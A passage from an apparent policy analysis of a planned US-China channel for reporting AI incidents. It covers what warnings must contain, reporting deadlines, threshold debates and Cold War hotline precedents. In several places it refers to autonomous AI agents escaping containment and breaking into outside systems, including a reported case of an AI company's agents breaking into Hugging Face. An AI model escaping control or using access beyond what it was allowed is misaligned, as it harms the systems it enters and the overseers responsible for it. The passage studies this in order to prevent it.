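If no warning arrives, the chance that the incident was an attack is about 45 per cent by the same calculation. An explanation that comes only after Beijing has complained barely changes this, because a guilty government would also call the incident an accident. If 95 per cent of innocent governments and 90 per cent of guilty ones would give that explanation, the chance falls only to 44 per cent.

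An incident channel can therefore make silence more alarming, because each government comes to expect a warning from the other. A government that sends none looks guilty, even if it is silent only because a company has not yet noticed that its agents are missing.

### What a warning would have to contain

A hostile government could also abuse the channel by sending a false warning as cover for an attack. If attackers sent warnings as often as innocent governments did, a warning would tell Beijing nothing, and the chance of an attack would stay at 30 per cent. A useful warning therefore has to contain facts that a real attacker would not want to give away. At a minimum, it would need to cover:

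- when the agents got out, and whether the company has stopped all of them
- which outside systems they entered, and from which network addresses and accounts
- what they copied, changed or left behind
- how they got in
- whom the victim's technical staff can call

The addresses and accounts matter most, because the victim can compare them with its own records and shut the intruders out. An intelligence agency that disclosed them all would lose its access. If it disclosed half and withheld the rest, the victim would have to keep searching but could at least check the half it was given.

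Some of these details are sensitive. If the agents got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full warning would reveal a flaw that the other government's hackers could exploit. The sender could report the flaw to the software's maker first, but that takes time. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA he thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two governments protect such information.

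### Who would send it, and when?

A government can tell another only about the AI incidents it knows of. Triolo says that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo expects this to require dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He lead the dialogue, but neither is likely to monitor network logs himself.

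American incident-reporting rules are too slow for this purpose. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI needed about a week to identify its agents in the Hugging Face case. If another company took as long and then used all 15 days, California would not hear from it until about three weeks after the break-in. Someone would then have to tell Washington, which would have to tell Beijing.

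China requires faster reporting. Its rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious one to the authorities. The rules seem mainly to cover harm to networks in China, so a company might not think they applied if its agent were loose on an American server.

Companies in both countries would also have reasons to delay. Reporting an incident to the government could expose a company to lawsuits or penalties, and its customers might hear of it. If the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, the company has less reason to look for one. It would be better to require developers of the most capable agents to monitor their tests continuously and to report an escape within hours, even if they cannot yet explain it.

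Experts differ widely on which AI incidents would call for a warning. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is any case in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that earlier talks had considered notice of incidents that reached the level of national security.

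Triolo's threshold would have required a warning about the break-in at Hugging Face if the platform had been Chinese. Chan's might not have, since nobody was hurt and no essential service failed. A threshold based on harm keeps trivial cases out of the channel, but the warning may come too late to prevent a misunderstanding. For example, intruders in a power company's network are most alarming before they have done anything, because the victim doesn't know what they will do.

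The two governments could use both thresholds. Technical staff could exchange short notices of any escape that reached the other country's systems, and pass the serious ones to their superiors. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. She distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is better suited to accidents, since a government that orders an attack is unlikely to report it. A government could still use the channel to deny responsibility for an attack by criminals.

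### Hotlines and incident agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements to stop accidents from turning into wars.

| Agreement | What each side would disclose | Was it used? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Whatever its leader chose to write | Yes, in several crises from 1967 |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Accidents that might cause a nuclear explosion, unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, some missile tests | Rarely for accidents, as far as is publicly known |
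| Incidents at sea agreement, 1972 | Planned actions dangerous to ships or aircraft, and details of collisions | Yes, routinely |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Serious AI incidents, so far undefined | No known use |

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline between their capitals. They preferred written messages to phone calls because translators could work from an exact text. Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told Moscow over the hotline that they were going only to investigate. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but not their purpose, and a victim of escaped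 AI agents would be in much the same position.

The 1971 agreement is the closest model for an AI channel, because it required each government to report certain accidents immediately. It applied only when an incident could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government had to judge that for itself. This threshold was vague enough to make it easy to keep quiet about an embarrassing mistake. In November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Jimmy Carter about the danger after newspapers reported the false alarm. Washington could have argued that the agreement did not apply, because no real objects had appeared on its sensors.

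Moscow was more open in October 1986, when a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev informed Ronald Reagan within about a day and assured him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. He had reason to be prompt, because his government had drawn worldwide criticism that spring for its silence about the Chernobyl disaster.

The 1972 agreement dealt with a much more common problem, American and Soviet warships harassing each other, sometimes until they collided. The two navies agreed on rules and signals, sent each other details of incidents through their naval attachés, and met every year to review complaints. By common estimates, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 within a few years. The meetings worked partly because naval officers ran them and kept them out of the newspapers. Engineers who investigate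 AI incidents could hold similar meetings, and would then know each other before a serious incident happened.

Washington and Beijing have a poorer record. They signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, but when an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing said the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

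UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that meetings under the 1998 agreement stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024. American officials tend to think such channels are most necessary when relations are bad. But Beijing has repeatedly closed or ignored them to show displeasure, which makes sense if stability means a healthy overall relationship.

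The military channels are open again. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two militaries held maritime talks in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit. The AI channel is vulnerable because the officials who run it also negotiate over trade. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. If a dispute like that stops the trade talks, the AI dialogue could stop too. Ideally, the technical staff who handle alerts would have standing orders to respond to them, whatever else is happening between the two governments.

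### How far does each side want to go?

Trump opposes global regulation of AI, and Jornal do Comércio reported that he repeated this in Shenzhen. The Straits Times noted that even when he agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His support for the alert system is compatible with his opposition to regulation, because a warning about an escaped agent does little to reduce that lead, whereas an international limit on training might reduce it a lot. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead makes it easier for him to approve talks.

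Bessent favours narrow cooperation on dangers that threaten both countries. Yeni Şafak reports that he suggested later talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Neither country would gain if terrorists acquired such weapons, so these subjects are easier to discuss than a limit on the most advanced models.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty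 "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Xi's public position is broader. He calls for coordination on AI safety as part of a stable relationship, and his foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. That role would give China and many smaller countries a voice in rules that American companies would have to follow, which helps explain why Trump refuses. After Shenzhen, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University again tied strategic stability to Taiwan, this time in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The planned action plan may therefore link AI to matters that Washington would rather keep separate.

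Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, favours shared terms for AI risks without shared parameters. Officials could agree on what counts as a loss of control, for example, without disclosing technical details of the models. This is close to what Bessent and Bresnick want, and it would remove the ambiguity about "SI incidents". But neither government would learn from shared terms how close the other's models were to a loss of control or any other danger they had defined.

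### How much would each side see?

A warning about an escaped agent would reveal something about the agent's capability, because it would describe a break-in the agent had carried out. It would also show that the company's containment had failed. But it would cover only one incident involving one model, and the company might already have a better model. The victim would probably have learned much of what the warning revealed from its own logs anyway.

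An exchange of testing practice could be more useful in the long run. Bessent spoke of methods, not results. If Chinese officials knew how CAISI tests a model for dangerous hacking skills, they could judge American claims about such tests more confidently, and American officials could do the same with Chinese claims. The two governments could also test the same open-weight model separately and compare their scores. That would show whether they measure danger in the same way, without exposing any secret model. Neither has announced such a plan, and it would still leave the companies' unreleased models out of view.

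Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires either country to disclose how many chips it has, what its armed forces do with AI, or how much of its AI research runs without people. Officials may talk about their aims, but they can easily state aims they don't hold. The channel is for reporting things that go wrong, so it wouldn't cover a laboratory that secretly automated its research without incident.
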